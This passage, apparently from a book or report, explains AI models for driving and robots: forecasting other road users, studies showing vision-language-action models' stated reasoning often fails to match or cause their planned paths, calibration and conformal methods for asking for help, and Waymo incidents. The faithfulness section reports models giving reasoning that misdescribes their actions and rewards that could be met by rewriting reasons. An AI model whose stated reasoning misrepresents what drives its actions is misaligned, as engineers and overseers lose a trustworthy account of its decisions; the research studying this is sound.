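The best model, o4-mini, did slightly better than the average person and slightly worse than the rules. The rules did best on social interaction, where general knowledge should have helped the models most. Many of those questions probably depend on geometry, since someone walking across the robot's path is likely to affect it whatever they intend. The models also did better on the social questions when given better information about positions and movement.

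These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But a robot that already tracks people can answer many of these questions with a few rules and very little computation, so a general model is worth running only if it answers the remaining questions well enough.

### When the forecast depends on the plan

In all of these tests, the model predicts what someone will do, and the answer stays the same whatever the robot does next. On a road, the other person also watches the robot and responds to it.

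Suppose a driverless car is about to join a motorway from a slip road. A driver in the nearest lane is almost level with it. The car can merge ahead of her, or wait and merge behind. She can slow down or keep her speed. The table gives the car's delay in seconds, with an abandoned merge counted as 20 because of the danger.

| | She slows down | She keeps her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | 0 | 20 |
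| Car waits | 6 | 4 |

Two of these outcomes work well: the car goes and she slows down, or the car waits and she keeps her speed. In the other two, both go or both hesitate.

Suppose she slows down 90 per cent of the time if the car starts to merge, but only 10 per cent of the time if it waits. In recordings, drivers on the slip road merge ahead 30 per cent of the time. A forecaster that doesn't know the car's plan averages over both cases:

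P(she slows down) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

With that forecast, the expected cost is 0.66 × 20 = 13.2 for merging and 0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 4 ≈ 4.7 for waiting, so the car waits, and it will do the same for later drivers. But if the planner uses the right probability of the driver's response to each choice, the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for merging and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 for waiting, so the car should merge. Trautman's robot needed a model of cooperation in the dining hall for the same reason.

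Relying on recordings can also make a car merge when it should wait. Some recorded drivers merged because the other driver had already slowed down, so the 90 per cent figure partly counts slowing that prompted the merge. If the car's own move would make her slow down only 70 per cent of the time, the expected penalty for merging is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the car should wait. In this example, merging is the better choice only if she slows down more than 79 per cent of the time. Recordings can't show how often she would slow down in response to the car, because they contain only what happened after the choice each driver actually made. To measure that, developers need tests on real roads, or simulated drivers who react realistically.

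A general model could help by recognising what kind of driver the car faces. If the other vehicle is an ambulance with its lights flashing, its driver may slow down for a merging car only 10 per cent of the time, which raises the penalty for merging to 18. Plug-and-Forecast asks a general model about emergency vehicles, but Luo and colleagues scored its forecasts against recordings, so their results don't show whether a car that used the answers would merge better.

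### What the other driver knows

The 90 per cent figure also applies only if the driver has seen the car. If a lorry is blocking her view, she believes the slip road is empty and will keep her speed. Predicting her correctly requires tracking what she believes separately from what is true.

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. In the standard version, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 solved about as many new stories of this kind as six-year-olds do.

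GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often passed the original tests but failed when small details of the story changed. In one classic test, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 the researcher Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5's failures on altered versions like this suggest that it had learned the story's usual pattern. The equivalent change on the road would be to replace the lorry with a glass bus shelter, through which the driver could still see the car.

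In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of components that respond when a representation, such as someone's belief, doesn't match the current state of the world. The same components respond when a photograph no longer matches the scene, and even in tasks that don't use natural language. So the model does more than repeat memorised stories, but much of what it uses isn't specific to minds. The study leaves open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

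A general mismatch detector could be enough in the case of the driver behind the lorry, provided the model first infers correctly what she can see. That is a problem of vision and geometry, which written stories don't test. In 2023, when GPT-4V labelled a pedestrian as looking towards the car, it was right only about 30 per cent of the time.

### Meaning or timing?

The same split between meaning and geometry appears in a test of much newer models. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, gave 23 models videos from six cameras around a car and compared their answers with people's:

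| Type of question | GPT-5.5 (score out of 100) | People (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| What another road user intends | 85.1 | 77.7 |
| How an object is moving | 65.4 | 80.3 |
| How two objects move relative to each other | 62.3 | 87.5 |
| Following an object over time | 61.2 | 90.1 |

GPT-5.5's leading score on intention may partly reflect agreement between models, because a model wrote the questions and reference answers before people removed the faulty ones. A much smaller model, MiMo-VL-7B, scored 82.7 on intention and only 15.2 on how objects were moving, which suggests that a model can answer many of the intention questions without following the movement. Flaws in the test are less likely to explain the weak results on motion, because people did much better on the same questions. *V2X-QA* (2026) similarly found that models were generally better at recognising scenes and visible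 road users than at assessing risk or predicting the next few seconds.

The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that reasoning in language doesn't have to reduce geometric precision, citing Waymo's EMMA, whose planned paths had an average error of 0.32 metres. However, EMMA was trained on driving trajectories, so its precision may have come from that training rather than from its general knowledge. Planning the car's own path is also easier in one respect than forecasting someone else's, because the car's destination is known.

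General models therefore help mainly with recognising what kind of vehicle this is, what its lights signal, and whether a person who isn't moving towards the road is getting ready to cross it. This helps most three or four seconds ahead, when several manoeuvres are still possible. In the last second or two, the car needs the exact time and place at which its path will meet the other road user's, and a specialised forecaster can calculate that from their movement in a few milliseconds.

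Understanding people's intentions also helps less when they behave unpredictably. In the simulated crossings of *VLM-VPI* (2026), a language model given six examples of real behaviour was right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for hand-written rules. The model was right in 98 per cent of cases where the pedestrian's intent was clear, but in only 71 per cent of the most ambiguous ones. In those cases, the car has to slow down enough to cope with whichever choice the pedestrian makes.

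## Do robots act on their stated reasoning?

A car that can't tell what a pedestrian will do should slow down. A model that reasons in words may well write that it will slow down, but it can still plan a path at the same speed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed, so it will slow down and steer slightly left. It then plans a path straight ahead at an unchanged speed.

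Engineers would like to use reasoning traces to find out why a car did something. This requires the trace to influence the car's path as well as match it. A model could plan the path entirely from the images and still write reasoning that matches it.

### A thousand rare scenes

Almost any reasoning trace fits a car going straight ahead at a steady speed, so ordinary driving is a poor test of whether a model acts on its stated reasoning. Wagner and colleagues spent two years recording mostly unusual situations on roads in south-west Germany. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes, including road closures, accidents, roadworks, snow and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour. Each scene comes with an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". A model receives camera images and the car's movement over the first four seconds, then plans the next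 five.

A plan scores up to 10 if it resembles what the human driver did, and up to 7 if it makes the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed. A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction scores up to 4, leaving the road scores 1, and a crash scores 0. Jerky or winding plans lose points.

Three reasoning models scored highest on the 400 test scenes: Alpamayo 2 Super (5.06), Alpamayo 1.5 (4.69) and Xiaomi's OneVL (3.91). Three driving networks that don't reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52. The exception among the reasoning models was AutoVLA, a research model that reasons before it plans. It scored 3.13, and its average position error of 22 metres was the largest of the seven.

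All these plans were scored against recordings, so other traffic could not react to them. When one model was tested in a simulator, the correlation between this score and a closed-loop score was 0.59, which means the score accounted for about a third of the variation in closed-loop results (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

### Turning sentences into actions

Wagner and colleagues compare four actions per scene: acceleration and steering in the first three seconds, and both again in the last two. Acceleration and steering each have five possible labels, ranging from strong braking to strong acceleration and from left to right. A small language model turns the relevant part of the trace into an embedding, and software picks the label whose reference embedding is most similar to it.

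Fixed rules label the path. Below 60 kilometres per hour, an average acceleration between −0.6 and 0.6 metres per second squared counts as keeping the same speed. Suppose a model writes that it will slow down slightly, and its path goes from 10 to 8.5 metres per second in three seconds. The acceleration is

(8.5 − 10) / 3 = −0.5 metres per second squared

so the comparison records a disagreement, although the car did slow down.

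The table shows how often all four actions agreed. It also compares the score of each model's own path with the score of its stated actions, simulated using a simple model of the car. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Full agreement (% of scenes) | Score of own path | Score of stated actions | Stated actions scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86 |
| OneVL | 39 | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80 |
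| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 14 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50 | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3 | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85 |

Full agreement ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, and was 14 per cent for the best planner, Alpamayo 2 Super. That figure is low partly because a single mismatch in a scene rules out full agreement. Alpamayo 2 Super matched 56 per cent of individual actions. If the four matches in a scene were independent, all four would occur together in 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent, of scenes.

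The comparison is also uneven. The general-purpose models had to fill in a form with four commands from a fixed list, while Alpamayo writes one sentence in its own style. A sentence such as "Nudge left because cones close the lane" doesn't mention speed, and the method may count that omission as a mismatch. When Wagner and colleagues also accepted the second most similar label, Alpamayo 2 Super's matches rose from 56 to 67 per cent, so up to a quarter of its mismatches may be borderline.

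Cosmos-Reason2's 50 per cent may be too high for a different reason. The model often copied the car's past positions as its plan, and the researchers replaced such plans with driving straight on at constant speed. The replacement automatically matches any reasoning trace that proposes carrying on as before.

Even so, the disagreement is too common for measurement alone to explain. GPT-5.6 Luna chose its commands from the list, yet its planned path fully matched them in only 39 per cent of scenes.

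### Which was right, the words or the path?

Wagner and colleagues carried out the stated actions using a kinematic model, a few equations that give a car's path from its acceleration and steering angle. They converted each command into a number. Below 60 kilometres per hour, "decelerate slightly" meant slowing by about 1.3 metres per second every second, and "steer slightly to the left" meant aiming for a point about a metre to the left.

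Eight of the ten models scored higher this way, although GPT-5.6 Luna's gain of 0.05 is within the margin of error. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models are "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". That is plausible for a general-purpose model, which was not built to write out 25 pairs of coordinates as text but has to do so here.

But the kinematic model also improves plans in ways unrelated to reasoning. Its paths are smooth and physically possible, and the researchers tuned its parameters on human driving from the same dataset. Running the same generic command, such as "maintain the current speed, steer straight", through the model in every scene would show how much of the gain comes from these effects.

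For both Alpamayo models, the driving path was better than the stated reasoning, possibly because training them to drive weakened their reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a scene influence the car and what would happen if they changed. Cosmos-Reason2, which shares Alpamayo 1.5's language backbone, answered 71 per cent correctly. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the gap between the two models may come from formatting, since answers the software couldn't parse counted as wrong.

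Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was only −0.1. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

### Removing and scrambling the trace

Agreement between a model's words and its path can't show whether the words caused the path. OneVL computes its path from internal values before it generates any text, so the text can't affect the path, yet its words and actions agree more often than Alpamayo's.

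Wagner and colleagues therefore hid the reasoning trace from the part of Alpamayo that generates the path, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating their reasoning. The scores barely changed. Alpamayo 2 Super went from 5.06 to 5.10, Alpamayo 1.5 from 4.69 to 4.81, AutoVLA from 3.13 to 3.30 and OneVL from 3.91 to 3.85. So the reasoning models' advantage on rare scenes probably comes from their training or their size rather than from reasoning during the drive. That fits the nuReasoning result, in which explanations helped a model learn, but writing them out while planning did not help.

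They also scrambled the traces of the two Alpamayo models by raising the temperature, which makes a language model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a high enough temperature, the traces became strings of unrelated words and symbols. Agreement between trace and path collapsed, but the planning score fell only moderately. Alpamayo can still plan with a scrambled trace because its path network also uses the backbone's internal values for the images.

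However, removing the trace could improve some paths and worsen others without changing the average score. To find out, researchers have to measure how far each path moves.

### Changing what the trace says

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for four models. They edited a model's own trace, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let it plan again from the same images. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

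effect of the meaning = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

Replacing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace with a false one moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, about five times as far. Deleting the trace moved it only 5 millimetres more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo 1.5 can therefore manage with the images alone when the trace is missing, but a wrong trace still pulls its path some way towards the mistake. This is awkward for safety, because a correct trace helps the model little and a false one can make its path worse. Chembu and colleagues found no change when they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory traces, but they tried this on only one scene, compared with 349 for Manalu and colleagues.

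AutoVLA behaved almost the opposite way. On the same scenes, deleting its reasoning moved the path by 0.67 metres, while negating the decision moved it by only 0.04 metres. The path apparently depends on there being some text in the usual place, but very little on what the text means.

Yet AutoVLA's stated reasoning usually matches its path. In another set of scenes, it went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 cases, which is another example of a trace describing the path accurately without determining it. Alpamayo 1.5 went to the side it had named in only 71 of 155 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. Part of this poor result may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. A car that says it will nudge left around cones on a right-hand bend can do so and still finish to the right.

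Manalu and colleagues also edited the images, erasing whichever object the model had given as its reason. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, so the stated reasoning depended on the scene. But the path didn't always change with the trace. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed roughly the same.

### Driving from habit

If the path doesn't come from the words, it may not come from the images either. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different information each time:

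| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images with reasoning, no motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model given no images did as well as the one given all the inputs. It had learned to continue the car's recent movement, the shortcut that NVIDIA's researchers tried to block by withholding past positions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans didn't restore the link between the plans and the reasoning.

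Song and colleagues then gave a trained model a slightly false speed. For a car doing 10 metres per second, for example, they would add 1 metre per second sideways, enough to shift its endpoint by 3 metres over three seconds. On average, the model's endpoint moved about twice as far as the false speed would account for. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, the model still wrote a correct reason for turning left, for example, but then planned a right turn. They found this kind of contradiction in every sample they inspected.

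These results are partly due to an easy test. A model without images can't respond to a red light, so its high score shows that the test required little vision, and it may have required just as little reasoning. The other traffic in the closed-loop runs didn't react to the car. KITScenes LongTail is a better test in that respect, and its removal experiment supports the same conclusion.

### Rewarding consistency

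The obvious remedy is to reward a model when its stated reasoning matches its path, as NVIDIA did in training *Alpamayo-R1*. *WorkDrive* (2026) applies the idea to roadworks, comparing the manoeuvre a model names with the direction its path curves. For one version, trained to give reasons and name a manoeuvre, the two matched 80 per cent of the time.

A model can earn such a reward by changing its path to fit its stated reasoning or by changing the reasoning to fit the path, but only the first makes the reasoning useful for driving. The reward also doesn't discourage reasoning that matches the path but gives an invented reason for it.

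Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, try to close part of this gap with Pinocchio, a small model that checks five links. The description must fit the image, the justification must fit the description, the chosen manoeuvre must fit the justification, and the path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They rewarded a model for passing these checks as well as for path accuracy. All five links held in 61 per cent of about 20,000 scenes from Germany, compared with 43 per cent for a model rewarded for path accuracy without these checks. The model rewarded for passing the checks had an average position error about 4 per cent higher.

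Google's Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also judged the final results, so some of the gain may be a closer fit to how Gemini scores results. The evidence on rare events is even weaker. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5.

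They acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent trace may not have caused the action.

### Commands for a second network

Another approach is to make the path depend on the words by design. The kinematic model does this completely, since it receives only the commands and the car's current motion. But four short commands lose a lot of detail. When Wagner and colleagues reduced the human drivers' paths to such commands and ran those through the model, the resulting paths scored only 5.93 out of 10.

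*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses richer commands, closer to what a driving instructor might say. A vision-language model looks at the scene and writes a reasoning trace, then a detailed instruction, for example to brake hard and edge a little to the right before halting at a sign. A second network plans the path from the instruction, the image and the car's recent motion. It never receives the trace, so the reasoning can affect the path only through the instruction.

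To train the two networks, Gao and colleagues had Gemini describe recorded paths in detail, including how hard the car braked and how far it drifted, so the second network learned from instructions that matched real movements. In closed-loop simulation, SteerVLA scored 90.7 out of 100, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, which uses one network to write its commentary and plan its path. Of the 4.8-point gain, 2.9 points came from splitting the network in two while keeping SimLingo's original labels, and 1.9 came from the more detailed labels and reasoning traces. On a subset of rare situations, SteerVLA led SimLingo by 8 points.

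This is better evidence than an open-loop score, because the car's own driving determined what situations it faced next. It still doesn't show that the second network always follows its instructions. That network also receives the image and could learn to drive from that alone. Swapping the instructions, as Manalu and colleagues did with traces, would test this. SteerVLA also uses only one camera, and the simulator pauses for the 2.5 seconds it takes to answer, which real traffic wouldn't do.

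### Tying each reason to a place in the image

A robot can perfectly carry out a command that is based on something that isn't there. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking every reason to a location in the image. People marked the things that should influence the driver in Waymo recordings of rare situations, with at most five per frame, ranked by importance. For each marked object, the labels give its location, what it is doing and what that means for the car. A rationale then combines these into an action and a path. The dataset has 416,119 frames.

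A model trained this way has to point at the worker by the cones before it can cite his signal as a reason to go. Engineers can then check whether a worker is there. After training, Alpamayo 1.5 found 79 per cent of the important objects, and 92 per cent of its points for those objects landed on them. It was less accurate at judging what the objects were about to do, getting 58 per cent of intentions right.

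Bao and colleagues report that the training cut the average position error over five seconds by 7.8 metres across eight models. Most of that reduction came from general models that could hardly plan a path beforehand, including one with an initial error of 28 metres. A fairer test compares the same training with and without the locations. Adding them reduced Alpamayo 1.5's error from 3.26 to 2.94 metres, or 10 per cent, and Qwen3-VL's from 3.21 to 3.04 metres.

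The locations evidently help a model learn to plan, at least when its plans are tested against recordings. They also make it much easier to spot when the model invents an object. But Bao and colleagues didn't edit or remove the reasons to see whether the path changed, so a model could locate the worker and describe his signal correctly while still basing its path on the car in front.

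## Does the robot know when it is unsure, and can a person help in time?

A model's tone doesn't reliably show how sure it is, just as its stated reasons don't reliably explain its path. An unsure robot can often slow down, wait or ask a person, but its software first has to detect the uncertainty.

### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Let C be the confidence a robot reports in a task, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot is perfectly calibrated if

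P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every c, so that it succeeds in 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort tasks into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

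Suppose a robot reports 90 per cent confidence on half its tasks and succeeds at 70 per cent of them. On the other half, it reports 60 per cent confidence and succeeds at 60 per cent. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

Poor calibration leads to bad decisions even when the decision rule is sound. An 11 per cent chance that the shape at the kerb was a child was enough to justify braking. If the detector wrongly outputs 1 per cent, the same rule lets the car drive on unless hitting a child is more than 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing.

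A fluent answer is poor evidence of confidence, because a language model generates words that are likely to follow the previous ones. It can write "The lane ahead is clear" just as fluently when the lane is blocked. The probability of the whole sentence is a poor guide too, because it falls with every extra word. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of four tokens has a probability of 0.66 and an answer of twelve tokens 0.28, even if both describe the same action. A model can also write that it is certain, but it generates that statement the same way, so the statement is poor evidence too.

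A robot needs more than good calibration to decide when to ask for help. A robot that succeeds in 80 per cent of its tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks will fail.

### Doubts that more information can remove

A confidence of 50 per cent can mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the event itself is undecided. Engineers can partly separate the two by training several networks and comparing their answers. If p is each network's probability that a car will turn left, and p̄ is the average, then

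p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

Suppose two networks both give a probability of 0.5. The total is 0.25, and all of it comes from the first term because the networks agree that the turn could go either way. If they give 0.1 and 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from disagreement, which more training data should reduce. The method can miss a lack of knowledge, since networks trained on the same recordings may agree on a wrong answer.

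Whether asking a person helps depends on what the robot is unsure about. A remote operator can look at a camera image and see whether a bus has its lights flashing, but can't know which way an undecided driver will turn. If an instruction is unclear, the person who gave it can quickly say what they meant.

### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for handling ambiguous instructions. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

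KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a written list of the objects. The model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths.

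Those confidences may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo adds conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. Engineers collect 400 example tasks, mark the right option in each and calculate

score = 1 − confidence in the right option

A high score means the model gave the right option little confidence. If the engineers will accept 15 per cent error, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

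(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341

This works because the score of a new task from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places before, between or after the 400 known scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st-lowest score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent.

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.70. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30:

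| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | Yes |
| The other three options, 0.05 each | 0.15 in total | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.85, it would be the only option left and the robot would go ahead. If all five options had a confidence of 0.20 each, none would remain, and the robot would also ask for help.

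This basic rule gives 85 per cent on average over many possible sets of 400 examples, but any one set could give less. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold in their experiments, chosen so that 99 per cent of calibration sets would give at least 85 per cent. By a rough calculation, that means using about the 357th score instead of the 341st.

### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that the surviving options include the right one in at least 85 per cent of new tasks. If the person always answers correctly, the robot also chooses the right action at least that often. The model's confidences don't have to be accurate, because a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time with Google's PaLM 2, asking for help in 67 per cent of tasks. With GPT-3.5,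 which was biased towards the letters D and E, it was also right 87 per cent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of tasks. Without any help, the robot was right 62 per cent of the time with PaLM 2.

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure can ask a lot of questions. In one test, a robot arm sorting toy food by a person's partly unknown preferences asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A person at home might accept that while the robot learns, but a passenger in a driverless taxi wouldn't.

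The guarantee covers only the choice of action. The kitchen robot chose correctly 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. The guarantee also depends on the written list of objects being correct. If perception overlooks the metal bowl, the robot cannot ask about it. People also make mistakes. If the robot asks for help in 67 per cent of tasks and 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, the promised 85 per cent could fall by up to 3.4 percentage points.

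The most serious limit is that new tasks have to resemble the 400 examples. Suppose the robot moves from the test kitchen to a cluttered home, where its confidence in the right option is below 0.30 in 40 per cent of tasks. The surviving options then leave out the right one in 40 per cent of tasks instead of 15. If the only surviving option is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. The calculation does not show the higher error rate until someone labels tasks from the new home.

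The guarantee can fail to protect against rare events even when conditions stay the same. A system with a 99 per cent guarantee could fail every time it encounters a situation that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, and the guarantee would still hold. Conformal prediction therefore offers little protection in rare situations unless engineers collect enough examples of them to calibrate on separately.

### Detecting failure during a task

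KnowNo chooses between a few written steps, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs many small movements, any of which can go wrong. Zollo and Zemel tested four such models on simulated tabletop tasks, measuring each model's confidence by the probabilities of the movement tokens it chose. OpenVLA, one of the four, was best calibrated about halfway through a task. Earlier, it had little information. Towards the end, it could be confident even though the task had already failed, because the token probabilities concern only the next movement. For example, after the arm has knocked over a bottle, the model may still assign a high probability to opening the gripper.

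Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. The gains for the other three models were smaller and less consistent. Zollo and Zemel also sketched a rule that would halt the arm when it is within a few inches of an object and the model's confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. The rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle in one run, but in another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded.

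The model's internal values predict failure better than its token probabilities do. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate from those values whether a task would fail. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the network gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 77 to 78 per cent of the time. Methods based on token probabilities did so 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network takes less than a millisecond to run.

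Gu and colleagues also used conformal prediction, but to limit false alarms. They set the alarm threshold from successful runs, so an engineer can limit false alarms to, say, 10 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. The method does not guarantee how many failures it will catch. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its thresholds in a similar way and tries to identify when a task starts to go wrong, which is useful because an alarm is too late once the bottle has fallen.

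These detectors have the same weakness as KnowNo when conditions change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE on a real robot arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) with recall (the share of failures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

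With a model called π0 controlling the arm, SAFE scored 0.41. A useless alarm that sounded on every run would have done better on this measure, scoring 0.73. That alarm would have a recall of 1, so its score means that about 58 per cent of the runs failed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues then trained and calibrated the detector on runs with added distractions and reworded instructions. Its score rose to 0.54 for π0, still below that of an alarm that always sounds. For a related model, π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. The experiment was small, with thresholds set from a few dozen runs, but training and calibrating with disturbances evidently helps. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't restore the formal guarantee when the robot meets a kind of disturbance that those runs didn't include.

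### A wrong answer in Austin

Driverless taxis rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from a car or suggests a path without steering it directly. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came to a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events:

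1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

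The incident did not involve a crash. It happened a month after a recall meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, and regulators were still asking in November whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

The car had done the hard part, which was to stop and identify the one fact that mattered. It would have done better to keep waiting than to ask the agent about it. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the agent answered "No". Four of the five human drivers who passed the bus did so before the answer came, so people at the scene were getting it wrong too.

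A careful system would treat the agent's answer as further evidence and not as the final word. Nobody has published how sure the car was, but suppose its cameras gave a 90 per cent chance that the signals were active, and suppose agents are right 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance is

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

A 16 per cent chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. The software should require much stronger evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" could kill someone, while a wrong "Yes" would delay the car by a minute.

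### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion, though Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage.

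City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have had other causes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and was once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

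A system that works every day can fail like this when many cars ask for help at the same time. If each question takes an agent half a minute, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, only 50 questions arrive each minute, and most cars get help right away. But if 700 cars reach dark signals and ask at about the same time, the last one waits five minutes, even if no other car in the country needs help. As with Mobileye's subsystems, calculations that assume independent events no longer hold when one cause affects them all.

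Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents might have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't contact an agent for help.

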